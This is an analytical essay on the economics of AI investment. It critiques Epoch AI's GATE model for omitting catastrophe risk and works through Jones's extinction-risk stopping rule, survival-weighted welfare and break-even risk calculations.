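The two additions lower investment for different reasons. The wedge gives the planner a false belief about research, so the lower spending is a forecast of what a flawed market might do, and the true optimum remains higher. Uncertainty can lower the optimum itself, because a planner who doesn't know whether automation will stop at 30% is right to spend less, even if that later proves too little. Since the wedge alone had little effect, most of the fall to 15% must come from uncertainty. Someone who shares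 the planner's doubts should therefore start from a figure much closer to 15% than to 24%.

In the *GATE* paper, the planner's doubts about full automation are always mistaken. The modellers wanted to study the transition to AI that can do everything, so full automation always happens in the model.

The two additions account for AI achieving less than expected, but not for AI doing harm. If AI could never do more than 30% of tasks, output could still rise to about 1.8 times its level without AI, according to the limits in the previous section. The planner would regret buying too many chips, but nobody would be worse off because AI systems worked badly or someone misused them.

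The paper suggests that GATE users could simulate policies by capping the size of training runs, taxing hardware or using ξ to represent a tax or subsidy on research. But if the planner already has correct beliefs, a cap can only reduce welfare or leave it unchanged, because the model contains no accident that the cap could prevent. The paper's long discussion of limitations covers topics such as data, labour markets and competition between companies, but not harm from AI.

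### Golub's objection

The economist Ben Golub raised this problem in a review of GATE for Epoch AI. He called the model "an impressive achievement", recommended publication, and thought a planner was a reasonable place to start. But he wanted the modellers to study what happens when private investment differs from the planner's choice, and noted that it could be either higher or lower.

Golub mentioned loss of control over weapons and biological hazards, as well as political instability, among the costs to others. Because the people who decide how much to invest don't fully consider either these costs or the benefits to others, he thought it was "not obvious that R&D is underprovided in reality", and he thought slowing development might be good for society.

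His review gives another reason for over-investment, unrelated to catastrophe. If one or a few companies will end up with most of the market, every competitor has a reason to spend heavily now to improve its chance of being among them. This works like a research subsidy. Much of the spending may only change which companies win, and society gains little from that.

Golub called the point about slowing down a side point and did not estimate the harms. He thought that adding taxes and subsidies to GATE would be easy and could change timelines considerably, because today's investment affects what is possible later. Potlogea and Ho, who later added their caveat about negative externalities, did not estimate them either.

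### How the verdict depends on the externalities

A small example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that AI companies spend $700 billion, and that the last dollar earns them exactly one dollar, so they have no reason to spend more. Each further $7 billion of spending lowers the private return on the next dollar by one cent. Suppose also that every dollar brings other people 50 cents of benefits, and that it causes them some amount of expected harm. The best level of spending is then:

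$700 billion × (1 + benefit to others per dollar − expected harm to others per dollar)

| Benefit to others per dollar | Expected harm to others per dollar | Best spending | Actual spending of $700 billion is |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $0 | $1,050 billion | too low |
| $0.50 | $0.20 | $910 billion | too low |
| $0.50 | $0.50 | $700 billion | right |
| $0.50 | $0.80 | $490 billion | too high |
| $0.50 | $1.50 | $0 | too high at any level |

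The companies behave the same way in every row because neither the benefits nor the harms to others affect their profits. An economist who saw only their spending and earnings could not tell the rows apart.

The probabilities involved can be tiny. Suppose a catastrophe would be as bad as losing ten years of world output, or $1,100 trillion, which is surely too low if it kills most people. Then 50 cents of expected harm per dollar means that an extra $100 billion of AI spending raises the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 22,000, which is too small a change for anyone to measure. If the extra spending instead lowered the chance by the same amount, for example by improving defences, it would add 50 cents per dollar to the benefits and strengthen the case for investing more.

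The example is too favourable to Golub in one respect, because it assumes that companies have already used up the good private opportunities. In GATE, the first dollars beyond current spending are each worth far more than a dollar. If that is right, a harm of 50 or 80 cents per dollar would lower the optimal level of spending, but not below what companies spend now. The harm would reverse the conclusion that the world under-invests only if it outweighed the very large gains that the model predicts from faster automation. So someone can accept that the externalities matter and still believe that the world under-invests, but only if they trust GATE's estimate of the benefits and assume some limit on the harm.

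### Reasoning from investment to growth

GATE calculates how much to invest from assumptions about technology. Wachter and Wachter instead start with what companies actually invest and work out how productive AI must have become to justify that spending.

They divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. In each, output depends on capital and on a productivity term z:

output = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

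Companies invest until the last dollar just breaks even. In this model, the capital they want is then proportional to productivity, z. AI capital wears out at 25% a year, so the $155 billion that the five companies spent in 2022 would have been just enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion.

From 2024 to 2027, actual and expected spending adds up to $2,452 billion. This has to replace what wears out in the first year, raise the stock to its new level, and then maintain the larger stock for three years. If m is the factor by which productivity has risen, this gives:

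2,452 / 620 = 0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m

Solving for m gives about 2.7. The companies are behaving as if a boom had already made the AI sector 2.7 times as productive. For individual companies, m ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

Wachter and Wachter then allow for further booms of the same size, with a 50% chance in 2029 and again in 2030, which gives three scenarios. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty.

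| Scenario | Further booms by 2030 | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

After 2030, they put the chance of another boom at 4% a year, based on stock prices. S&P 500 dividends are so low relative to share prices that investors seem to expect them to grow about 7% a year after inflation. A boom that multiplies productivity by 2.7 would produce that growth on average if it happened about once every 25 years.

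These are large effects, but even two more booms bring AI investment to only about an eighth of GATE's $25 trillion. So someone can believe that AI will increase GDP by more than half within a few years and still think that GATE's planner spends far too much. At the other extreme, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity by only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. If he is right, companies are already spending more than they will earn back.

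The method can't show whether companies invest too little, because it assumes that they invest the right amount. Wachter and Wachter discuss what happens if they don't. Managers may be too optimistic, as telecommunications companies were when they laid too much optical fibre in the 1990s. Companies may also spend too much in a race for the whole market, as Golub suggested. In both cases, the true productivity gain would be smaller than 2.7-fold. Managers who are afraid of risk or attached to old habits might invest too little, and then the gain would be larger. In a June call published as The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Jessica Wachter warned against learning too much from the fibre boom, since "there's also such a thing as investing too little". She also said that the model leaves out benefits that spread from AI companies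 to the rest of the economy.

### Disasters in the investment model

Wachter and Wachter include disasters, but not ones that AI causes. When they calculate interest rates and stock returns, they assume a 3.6% chance each year of an event such as a depression, in which consumption falls by about 15%. Economists have long used similar numbers to explain why investors demand a high return on shares. The chance and size of the loss are the same with or without AI, and they are not used to calculate the 2.7-fold boom. AI productivity can only jump up or stay the same.

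Wachter and Wachter adapted the model from earlier work on companies facing rare disasters, replacing the disasters with booms. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, noted that their paper covers only the upside of AI and contrasted it with a 2026 paper by Chow and colleagues, in which misaligned AI can destroy the value of companies.

Adding such a disaster would hardly change the model's predicted investment. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI companies need to earn 15% a year on their capital, plus enough to replace the 25% that wears out each year. An investor who believed in a 1% yearly chance of human extinction would need about one percentage point more to make up for the lost profits, and the calculation leaves out everyone else's death. In their equations, this reduces the desired stock of AI capital by about 4%. So current spending is compatible both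 with investors who think extinction is impossible and with investors who think it has a 10% chance of happening within a decade.

### What the gap can show

The gap could mean that the world invests too little, that the model is wrong, or that it leaves out important costs. These can all be true at once. Companies could be neglecting some valuable research while GATE overstates the benefits of chips and leaves out the risk of catastrophe.

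There is some evidence of under-investment. AI companies surely don't capture all the benefits of their research, and the wedge in GATE probably understates how much this discourages them. The four large companies also plan to spend about 77% more in 2026 than in 2025, so they seem to have found the earlier level too low for their own purposes. But a bubble or a race would produce the same increase, which is very small compared with the 61-fold gap.

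Most of the gap probably comes from errors in the model. Chips are ordinary private property, so a company that could earn the returns GATE predicts would have strong reason to buy more chips and raise money for them. It is more likely that GATE overstates how quick and easy automation would be than that nearly all investors are missing an opportunity this large.

Companies would bear little of the cost of a catastrophe, so the danger can't explain why they spend so little. Including it in the model would instead lower the planner's optimum, possibly to less than companies spend today. Better data on spending and profits wouldn't be enough to estimate the reduction, because it depends on how much AI investment changes the chance of a catastrophe and how bad the catastrophe would be.

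## Where a catastrophe would enter the calculation

GATE tracks no quantity that measures harm. Seven of its quantities carry over from one year to the next: the number of workers, ordinary capital, the stock of AI chips, hardware efficiency, software efficiency, effective compute and the size of the largest training run. Users also see results for output, consumption, investment and the share of tasks automated.

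The nearest thing to a side effect is waste heat. In *GATE*, the computing power that the planner can use is:

usable computing power = Q / (1 + Q / C_L)

Q is the computing power of all AI chips, and C_L is a ceiling of 2 × 10^38 operations a year, about 20 billion times the starting stock. The modellers got this ceiling by letting computing use at most 1% of the energy the Earth gives off each year. Epoch AI explains in its documentation that more heat than this might have "massive environmental effects". The model leaves out any harm to people from the heat. It represents environmental damage only as a poor return on hardware, because each extra chip adds less usable computing power as the stock of chips approaches the ceiling.

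### A cap on training runs

A cap on training runs therefore has no benefit in GATE, only a calculable loss of output. Suppose governments permanently cap runs at 10^30 operations, 20,000 times the largest run at the start of 2025. At the default settings, AI would never do more than about 39% of tasks. For a given amount of ordinary capital, output could then rise to at most 2.3 times its level without AI.

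A temporary cap costs less. If it delays full automation by one year, and automation would otherwise have arrived in ten years and made people ten times richer, the delay costs 0.89 years of present consumption, or about $71 trillion. This figure is the same whether the extra year does nothing for safety or saves everyone's life. The calculation has no input for a belief that the cap would, for example, halve a 10% risk of extinction.

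### Adding survival to the planner's sum

To include the risk, the planner can multiply each year's welfare by the probability that the catastrophe has not happened yet:

∫ S(t) × e^(−(β − g)t) × u(c(t)) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

S(t) = e^(−H(t)), where H(t) is the sum of the hazard rate h from the start until year t

S(t) now stands for survival, not software efficiency. The rest is GATE's welfare sum, with discount rate β, population growth g and consumption per worker c. The formula treats a catastrophe as the end of all welfare. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) uses the same survival formula for events that kill everyone or permanently reduce global welfare to about zero.

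Hazards add up over time, but the probability of catastrophe rises less than proportionally with the total. A total hazard of 0.69 means a 50% chance of catastrophe, and twice that, 1.39, means 75%.

The example of a planner with only two dates shows how survival changes the best investment. Suppose that investing I of today's 100 units now also creates a probability p(I) that nobody is alive at the later date. The planner maximises:

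u(100 − I) + w × (1 − p(I)) × u(100 + R × I)

As before, R is the return per unit invested and w is the weight on later welfare. The planner should keep investing until one more unit changes this sum by nothing, which happens when:

w × (1 − p) × R × u′(later) = u′(now) + w × p′ × u(later)

Here u′ is the welfare from one more unit of consumption, and p′ is the extra risk from one more unit of investment. Without the last term, this is the ordinary rule that the marginal benefit of investing must equal its marginal cost. The last term adds another cost, the extra risk multiplied by everything people would lose if they died.

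The rule for a planner with many years ahead has the same form:

marginal benefit = marginal cost + added hazard × value of survival

The value of survival is the total welfare people can still expect, discounted and adjusted for later risks. A chip bought today may raise the hazard for many years, so the planner has to sum the last term over those years.

This example uses a return of 20, a weight of 0.5 and log utility, which gave an optimal investment of 30 units without risk. It also assumes that a year of life at today's consumption is worth six times that consumption. The table compares a risk that grows with investment to a fixed risk of the same total size.

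| Risk added by each unit invested | Optimal investment | Total risk at that investment | Optimal investment if the same total risk were fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 0% | 30.0 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 23.7 | 2.4% | 29.4 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 11.2 | 5.6% | 28.7 |
| 1 percentage point | 5.6 | 5.6% | 28.7 |
| 3 percentage points | 0 | 0% | 30.0 |

A fixed risk of 5.6% hardly changes the plan, because investing less would not reduce it. If the risk comes from the investment itself, the planner cuts spending by more than half. So to correct a figure like $25 trillion, the planner has to know both the total risk from AI and how much of it depends on the spending.

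### A constant hazard

If the hazard rate is the same every year and spending does not affect it, S(t) is e^(−ht). The planner's discount factor then becomes e^(−(β + h − g)t), as if the discount rate had risen from β to β + h. A 1% yearly risk of extinction turns GATE's default of 5% into 6%. GATE accepts rates from 3% to 7%, so someone who starts from the default can represent a constant hazard of up to 2% a year by raising the discount rate. GATE's graphs would then describe a world in which the catastrophe has not happened yet. The graphs end after 80 years, and at 1% a year the chance of still being in that world by then is about 45%.

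Environmental economists have known this result for decades. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, studied a fishery that might collapse and summarised earlier research. They wrote that the loss of future value "works identically to an increase in the discount rate", and compared it to how a higher risk of dying affects an individual. If the fish may be gone next year anyway, people have less reason to leave them in the sea now.

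The same reasoning can discourage safety work. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build advanced AI, Growiec and Prettner found that higher existential risk makes people more impatient, so they invest less in reducing that risk. A GATE user who represents danger only through a higher discount rate would model this impatience but none of the reasons for caution.

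Raising the discount rate works only if the hazard is constant and the loss is total. It can't represent a danger that is high for a few years and then passes, because GATE uses one discount rate for the whole simulation. It can also be wrong for a catastrophe that leaves survivors. When Polasky and colleagues assumed a fixed chance that fish in a fishery would start to reproduce more slowly, with the existing stock unharmed, the threat did not change the best harvest before the slowdown.

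### A hazard that rises with capability

Most worries about AI concern a hazard that depends on what people build. The economist Li Gan modelled such a hazard for a single AI laboratory. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes state hazard, the danger of having a system of a given capability in the world, from step hazard, the danger of moving on to a more capable one. State hazard builds up with every month spent at a level of capability, and step hazard with every gain in capability. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both:

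hazard = e^(−safety knowledge) × (state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × speed of progress)

Gan took the size of the danger from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the example, going at full speed from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of losing control of AI. The 75% is a judgement rather than an estimate from data. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which also assumes 75%, divides the hazard equally between the two kinds and places three quarters of it in the last three months. On these assumptions, nearly all of the early spending would look safe at the time.

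A hazard like this would add a risk of catastrophe to three of GATE's five uses of output: AI chips, chip research and algorithm research. All three increase effective compute and so allow larger training runs. Factories and other ordinary capital would add to that risk only to the extent that their output later pays for more AI. The planner would therefore move money from AI to ordinary capital, and might also run more copies of existing systems instead of training stronger ones.

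No existing GATE setting produces this change. A higher discount rate makes factories less attractive along with AI chips. The research wedge lowers the apparent return on research but not on chips. Doubts about full automation reduce the expected benefit of spending, but they disappear once a large enough system shows that automation can continue. A hazard, by contrast, may be highest at that point.

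A tax of the kind that Golub wanted to see in GATE could bring catastrophe into the calculation. The right tax on each dollar of AI spending would equal the hazard that dollar adds multiplied by the value of survival. GATE supplies neither number, so someone would have to answer the safety question before entering the tax.

The fishery also shows how AI differs from the environmental problems for which economists first developed these models. Leaving fish in the sea is an investment, and a larger stock is less likely to collapse. Impatience is therefore a reason to catch more fish and caution a reason to catch fewer, which is why Polasky and colleagues described the overall effect of a possible collapse as ambiguous. With AI, investment increases the risk as long as more capability means more danger, so impatience and caution both lower the planner's AI spending. They have opposite effects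 only on spending for safety research, which costs money now and protects people later.

Competing companies may not follow the planner's rule even if a catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* analyses a race in which all competitors suffer the same loss whoever causes it. The loss then cancels out of each competitor's decision about when to deploy, so a worse catastrophe does not slow the race.

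### Why the level of utility matters

If survival is certain, a planner only compares amounts of consumption. Adding a constant to everyone's utility in every year raises the total for all spending plans equally, so the best plan stays the same. If a plan can affect survival, the constant can strongly affect which plan is best, because people receive it only while they are alive.

GATE's utility formula, (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η), is zero when c equals 1, so the value it gives a year of life depends on the unit of consumption. World consumption of $80 trillion, divided among 3.6 billion workers, is about $22,000 each. If c is in dollars, a year of life is worth about 200 times a year's consumption. In thousands of dollars, it is worth about 7 times a year's consumption, and in multiples of today's consumption, it is worth nothing. In millions of dollars, the value is negative, so the planner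 would regard extinction as an improvement. All four units lead to the same investment path in GATE.

Multiplying GATE's existing formula by a survival probability would therefore give a meaningless answer. Jones avoids this by setting the utility of being dead to zero and adding a constant to the utility of being alive, chosen so that a year of life has the value people seem to place on it. If that value is 6 times today's annual consumption, and consumption is measured relative to today's, the constant to add to GATE's formula is 6.

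The constant has a large effect in the two-date example. Suppose each unit invested adds 0.5 percentage points of risk. If a year of life at today's consumption is worth six times that consumption, the planner invests 11.2 units. The planner invests 6.3 units if the multiple is 12, and 21.4 if it is zero. Without the risk, the planner invests 30 units in all three cases.

### A break-even calculation

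The following calculation estimates how much extra risk would cancel the gain from faster automation. It is only an illustration, since no version of GATE produces it.

With world consumption of about $80 trillion a year and a life-year multiple of 6, a year of everyone's life is worth $480 trillion. Repeating this amount every year forever and discounting it at 5% gives:

$480 trillion / 0.05 = $9,600 trillion

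This value of survival is nearly nine times the $1,100 trillion assumed for a catastrophe in the earlier example of harm to others. At the higher figure, adding a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is equivalent to losing $9.6 billion.

Now suppose that more AI spending brings full automation forward by a year, and that this is worth $50 trillion, about what workers worldwide earn in a year. The gain is cancelled by an added risk of:

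$50 trillion / $9,600 trillion = 0.52%

So a planner should refuse the faster path if it raises the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 190. The next table changes one input at a time, except in the last row.

| Change to the example | Value of survival | Break-even added risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | $9,600 trillion | 0.52% |
| Discount rate of 3% | $16,000 trillion | 0.31% |
| Discount rate of 7% | $6,900 trillion | 0.73% |
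| Gain of $30 trillion | $9,600 trillion | 0.31% |
| Gain of $71 trillion | $9,600 trillion | 0.74% |
| People already ten times richer | $11,900 trillion | 0.42% |
| Life-year multiple of 2.2 | $3,500 trillion | 1.4% |
| Multiple of 2.2 and discount rate of 7% | $2,500 trillion | 2.0% |

The $30 trillion gain is the same $50 trillion discounted over ten years, and the $71 trillion is the cost of a one-year delay in the temporary-cap example.

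The life-year multiple makes the biggest difference. The figure of 6 is an American average, and consumption per person worldwide is about a quarter of the American level. At that level, Jones's formula with GATE's utility curvature gives a multiple of about 2.2. Using 2.2 instead of 6 for the whole world nearly triples the break-even risk. Some people will object to valuing survival less because people are poor, but a planner who cares about poverty also has more reason to want growth.

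The calculation so far leaves out the cost of the faster path. If gaining the $50 trillion takes $25 trillion of investment, the net gain is $25 trillion and the break-even risk falls to 0.26%. If the gain is worth only $30 trillion today, the net gain is $5 trillion, and an added risk of about 0.05%, or 1 in 1,900, cancels it.

At GATE's optimum, the last dollar invested yields no net gain, so even a small hazard that rises with AI spending must lower the optimal investment. It could fall from $25 trillion to $24 trillion or to almost nothing, depending on how quickly the risk grows with spending. The first dollars yield large net gains that could justify some risk, but the last few trillion could justify hardly any.

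The same figures can be used to estimate the value of slowing down. In Gan's model, a laboratory can first devote all its computing power to safety research and then repeat the path it would have followed at full speed. One version of this policy reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately. At $9,600 trillion for survival, the reduction in risk would be worth about $6,400 trillion. Even if AI services were worth as much as all of today's consumption, the loss would be $52 trillion. If the policy always reduced the total hazard by the same proportion, its benefit would exceed that loss as long as the risk at full speed was above about 0.6%. Someone who thinks the risk is far below that could reasonably reject the policy.

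The break-even example leaves out several things that could move the result in either direction. AI might cure diseases or prevent other catastrophes, which would justify accepting more risk. The example also counts a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of humanity. Jones notes that many people feel the two are different, and treating extinction as worse would justify accepting less risk.

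It also assumes that faster development adds risk instead of bringing the same risk forward. Suppose full automation carries a 9% chance of extinction whenever it arrives. Moving it forward by a year then creates a 9% chance of losing one year of everyone's life, an expected loss of about $43 trillion, and a 91% chance of gaining $50 trillion, an expected gain of about $46 trillion. These nearly cancel, so a $50 trillion gain can justify bringing forward a risk of about 9%, but it can't justify adding a new risk of even 1%.

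## How the advice changes when extinction is possible

Charles Jones built a much simpler model than GATE to study how long a society should keep running AI if it makes people richer but might kill everyone. He circulated the working paper in November 2023, and the journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*. The planner in his model chooses only T, the number of years to run the AI. The model has no chips, research budgets or automated tasks.

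### Jones's stopping rule

While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and the hazard rate of extinction is δ. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times its starting level c0, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Jones makes all of this happen at once: everyone faces the whole risk immediately, and the survivors consume the higher amount forever. Expected welfare is then:

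e^(−δT) × N × u(c0 × e^(gT)) / ρ

N is the number of people and ρ is the discount rate. Running the AI for another year adds a chance δ of losing everything, which costs δ × u(c). It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c). The planner should continue as long as the gain is larger than the loss, or in other words as long as:

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) < g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, which is about 6 in the United States today. So the planner runs the AI until this ratio reaches g/δ. The population and the discount rate cancel out because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

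Jones sets g at 10% a year, five times the American growth rate of the past 150 years. If δ is 1%, the ratio g/δ is 10, so the planner stops when the life-year multiple has risen from 6 to 10. With log utility, the multiple is 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when consumption is e^4, or about 55, times today's level. With γ = 2, the multiple is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher than today's.

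| Utility curvature γ | Years of AI if δ = 1% | Consumption relative to today's | Total extinction risk | Years of AI if δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% | 0 |
| 1.45 (GATE's default) | 8.8 | 2.4 | 8% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

The row for 1.45 is a new calculation with Jones's formula, and the other rows are his. At δ = 2%, the ratio g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the best choice is never to start using AI, whatever the curvature of utility. With log utility, doubling the hazard changes the advice from using AI for 40 years to never using it.

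Jones doesn't accept the log result. In a talk that the San Francisco Fed published as *Chad Jones* (2025), he said "there's no way I would take a one in three chance" and concluded that his preferences were not logarithmic. This is a reasonable way to choose a curvature, but it means intuitions about extinction partly determine a number that economists normally estimate from saving and investment.

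### GATE's curvature in Jones's formula

With γ = 1.45, the life-year multiple is 8.22 × c^0.45 − 2.22, which equals 6 at today's consumption. The planner stops when:

8.22 × c^0.45 − 2.22 = 10

This gives c = 2.41. At 10% growth, consumption reaches that level in 8.8 years. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of extinction over that time is 8.4%.

So a planner with the same utility curvature as GATE's would stop when people are about 2.4 times richer. Under GATE's output limits, given earlier, automating 41% of tasks is enough to raise output that much. GATE's planner invests $25 trillion mainly to bring forward full automation, but Jones's planner would stop long before then because the extra consumption would no longer justify the danger.

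The comparison is loose, since AI plays different roles in the two models. In Jones's model, AI helps people find new ideas, and the ideas remain when the AI is switched off. In GATE, AI systems do the work themselves, so their output would stop if they were switched off.

The curvature of 1.45 is uncertain. The *GATE* paper cites a review of 2,735 estimates of how readily people shift consumption between years. The American average implies a curvature of about 1.7, but the modellers chose a lower number because richer households seem to have lower curvature. (The paper lists 1.45 as the default but mentions 1.5 in the explanation.) At 1.7, Jones's planner would run the AI for 6.2 years and accept a 6% risk.

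A more basic problem is that these estimates come from ordinary financial decisions, and nobody has observed people trading large increases in wealth against the survival of humanity. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also prefer a curvature above 1, but they call this use of the utility function "uncharted territory" and advise caution with their results.

### The highest acceptable hazard

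Jones wrote that his hazard rates of 1% and 2% are "completely made up". That is a serious objection to treating 8.8 years as advice. But the rule can also be used the other way round, to find the hazard rate at which the planner would refuse to start:

10% / 6 = 1.67% a year

A hazard rate of 1.67% a year adds up to a risk of about 15% over a decade. Curvature does not affect the 1.67% threshold, because Jones sets the life-year multiple to 6 at today's consumption in every version.

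The planner would not accept a 15% risk in exchange for ten years of AI. At exactly 1.67%, the planner is indifferent about starting and would want to stop as soon as people became any richer. A full decade of AI is worthwhile only if the total risk over those ten years is below about 13% with log utility, 9% with GATE's curvature, 5% with γ = 2 and 2% with γ = 3.

The threshold also depends on whose life-year multiple the planner uses. With the worldwide multiple of 2.2 instead of the American multiple of 6, the threshold rises to 4.6% a year. At δ = 1%, the planner would run the AI for 23 years and accept a 20% risk. Jones makes the same point about poor countries, where higher living standards are worth more relative to survival.

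This raises the problem of who decides how much risk to take. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, quotes Jones saying that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. A laboratory founder with nearly logarithmic utility could sincerely believe a gamble is good for humanity even if most people would refuse it. The planner avoids this disagreement only because the model assumes everyone has the same preferences.

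### Growth that would happen without AI

Two of Jones's simplifications look questionable: all the growth and risk arrive at once, and the economy doesn't grow at all when the AI is off. Tom Houlden changed both in a post for effective altruists, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (2024). In his version, growth and risk build up year by year, and consumption grows at 2% a year after the AI is switched off.

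Spreading growth and risk over time would not change Jones's rule if the economy stopped growing when the AI was switched off. One more year of AI would still carry an expected loss of δ times the value of the whole future, and would still raise all later consumption by a fraction g.

Growth without AI matters more because only the extra growth counts as a benefit, so the planner compares the risk with 8% instead of 10%. People also have more to lose, because their future would be getting better anyway. Houlden found that with nearly logarithmic utility and a 1% hazard, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. With γ = 2 or 3, the planner no longer starts at all.

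The same change can be applied to the calculation with GATE's curvature. With GATE's discounting and population growth, surviving is now worth about 7.6 times as much as a year of consumption on the relevant scale, up from 6. The threshold becomes:

(10% − 2%) / 7.6 = 1.06% a year

Over ten years, this comes to about 10% instead of 15%. At δ = 1%, the planner runs the AI for only about one year, instead of the 8.8 years under Jones's rule. The hazard is just below the level at which it's best not to start.

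If AI raises growth far above 10%, growth without AI matters less. At 30%, for example, the extra growth is still 28 percentage points. But Jones now expects the acceleration to take a long time. Simulated growth in Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, stays well below 10% for decades because of "weak links", his term for bottleneck tasks. If AI raised growth only from 2% to 4%, the threshold would fall to about 0.26% a year, or 2.6% over a decade.

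Weak links may not slow the dangers the way they slow growth. Jones argues that they could make the risks arrive sooner, since someone who misuses AI only needs to damage one essential part of a system, such as the financial system or a virology laboratory. Society could then face much of the danger before getting much of the growth.

### Published estimates of the risk

The thresholds can be compared with estimates of the danger. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey in which experts' median estimate was 5%. His own baseline is 1% over ten years. His main simulations range from zero to 2%, and a variant goes up to 10%. A forum post that adapts his model, *Modifying Jones’ AI Dilemma Model*, reports a median of 25% from a chart of published estimates. People who volunteer an estimate may worry more than others, so the chart is weak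 evidence of what experts in general believe.

The next table spreads each of these estimates evenly over ten years and assumes that the hazard stays the same afterwards. It uses GATE's curvature and 10% growth with AI.

| Risk over ten years | Hazard rate per year | Best running time, Jones's rule | Best running time if the economy grows 2% without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (Jones's baseline) | 0.10% | 56 years | 47 years |
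| 5% (survey median) | 0.51% | 22 years | 13 years |
| 10% (top of Jones's higher range) | 1.05% | 8 years | 1 month |
| 25% (median in the chart) | 2.88% | 0 | 0 |

People who think the risk is as low as Jones's baseline assumes can therefore include extinction in the calculation and still favour decades of rapid AI growth. If the risk is zero, as in GATE, there is no reason to stop at all. At the other extreme, the AI Futures Project's example of a 75% risk within 18 months corresponds to a hazard rate of 92% a year. Under Jones's rule, growth would have to exceed 550% a year to make that risk acceptable.

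The survey's 5% is harder to interpret. Spread over twenty years instead of ten, it means a hazard of only 0.26% a year. But it also averages over futures where AI remains fairly ordinary and futures where it transforms the economy, and Jones thinks rapid growth and extinction are most likely in the same futures. If experts see a 50% chance of AI that can produce 10% growth, and think only such AI could cause extinction, then their 5% means a 10% risk in the futures where that AI arrives, which is at the lower threshold.

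Most of these estimates can fall on either side of the thresholds, depending on such details. If the model includes extinction, the advice may still be to accelerate or may change to stopping, depending on a probability that GATE's users never have to enter.

### Infinite consumption

Jones's other model avoids the need to choose a hazard rate. Society decides once whether to adopt AI. With some probability everybody dies immediately, and otherwise consumption grows faster forever. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year. The highest acceptable risk is:

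1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI if everyone survives)

Jones also considers the extreme case of a singularity, in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite. The table shows the highest acceptable risk for each case and includes another new row for GATE's curvature.

| Utility curvature γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
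|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 1.45 (GATE's default) | 11.3% | 18.6% | 34.6% | 39.0% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Moving from 10% growth to infinite consumption hardly changes the answer when γ is 2 or 3, because utility is then bounded and extra consumption can add only a limited amount of welfare. With γ = 2, a year of life gives 6 units of welfare at today's consumption and 7 at infinite consumption.

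If AI makes consumption infinite but doesn't help people live longer, the highest acceptable risk is:

1 / (1 + (γ − 1) × v) × 1 / (1 + (γ − 1) × g0 / r)

Here v is today's life-year multiple, g0 is growth without AI, and r is the discount rate plus the death rate minus the birth rate. Jones sets r at 2%. When γ = 2, the first fraction, which is the share of maximum welfare that people lack today, is 1/7. The second is 1/2, because growth without AI would eventually supply much of the missing welfare. Their product is 1/14, or 7.1%.

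Log utility has no maximum, so infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and much of economics uses a curvature (γ) above 1, which bounds utility. GATE uses 1.45, so its utility is bounded, but at that value people today have only 73% of maximum welfare. They have more to gain than at γ = 2, so the acceptable risk is 19% instead of 7%.

In the 2025 talk, Jones gave limits of 2% at γ = 2 and 0.5% at γ = 3 for the case with 10% growth. These are lower than the working paper's 4.9% and 1.9%, so they favor more caution.

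But a maximum based on today's goods may be too low. Houlden mentions the economist Philip Trammell's argument that new products can raise it. A thousand years ago, even infinite wealth could not have bought modern medicine. If AI invents things that today's money cannot buy, treating its benefits as more of the same consumption understates them. The cautious result therefore depends on what AI provides, and most importantly on whether it lengthens life.

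### Longer lives

Jones assumes that without AI, everyone faces a 1% chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. If AI halves the death rate, life expectancy doubles to 200 years, and the acceptable risk at γ = 3 rises from 1.9% to 26.5%.

Longer lives avoid the problem of diminishing returns. When people are already close to maximum welfare, total welfare is roughly that maximum divided by r. Halving the death rate lowers r from 2% to 1.5%, so the future becomes a third more valuable. A planner would give up a quarter of the larger amount to get it:

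1 − 1.5% / 2% = 25%

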